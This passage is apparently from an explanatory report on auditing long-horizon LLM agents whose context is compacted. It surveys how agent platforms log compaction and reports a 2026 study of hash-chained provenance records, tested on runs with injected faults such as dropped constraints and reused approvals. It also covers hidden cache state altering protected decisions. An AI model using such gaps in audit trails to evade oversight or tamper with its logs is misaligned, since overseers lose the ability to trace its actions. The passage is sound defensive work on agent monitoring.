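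Some existing software keeps the full log. Vectara's *Compaction*, the documentation for a commercial agent platform, explains that compaction hides older events from the model but leaves them available to developers, and that the agent can search them with a tool. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, the documentation for a transcript scanner, describes a default setting that joins the messages from before and after each compaction into one conversation, and another that shows only the messages after the last compaction. The joined version is better for finding out what the agent did, but it can't by itself show what the agent could still see.

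The record also has to identify the kind of compaction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* lists several kinds in the institute's evaluation software. One has a model write a summary, another removes items such as tool results and reasoning, and a third drops part of the message history. The last two may leave no summary to inspect, so the log must identify the removed messages. The automatic setting first tries a method supplied by the model's developer and uses a written summary if that isn't available, so an auditor can't tell from the setting alone which one ran.

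*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes creating a record each time information enters or leaves the agent's context. At each compaction, the software would list which user constraints and identifiers the summary kept or dropped. It would also store a pointer to the full transcript and a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. When the software assembles a new context, it would record hashes of the instruction files, tool descriptions and memories it loaded. For each action, it would record the tool, the inputs and any approval. Every record would include the hash of the previous one, so later edits or deletions would break the chain of hashes. The agent would not have permission to change the log.

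They tested the design on 240 runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault, such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval.

| What the log recorded | Faulty runs detected | False alarms | Step that caused the fault identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of agent events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Proposed records, simple automatic checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
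| Proposed records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The simple checks failed only when a summary dropped a paraphrased constraint without removing any identifier. Detecting such an omission requires a model to compare meanings, and that model could also make mistakes. When the team removed the records of how each summary differed from the text it replaced, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 83.3%. Without the links from each piece of text to its source, the share fell to 48.3%.

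These scores probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the team designed the records around the same types of fault it then introduced. The test still shows how little a list of tool calls reveals about a fault that began in a summary. Storage isn't much of an obstacle, since records averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand transfers, in addition to the original transcript.

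Even an exact copy of the agent's visible text can be incomplete, because cached states can hold content from text that the software has removed. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which cached states from a canceled branch of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the branch's text was no longer in the request. They recommend recording which cache the model used for each saved version of the session, or noting that the provider doesn't disclose it.
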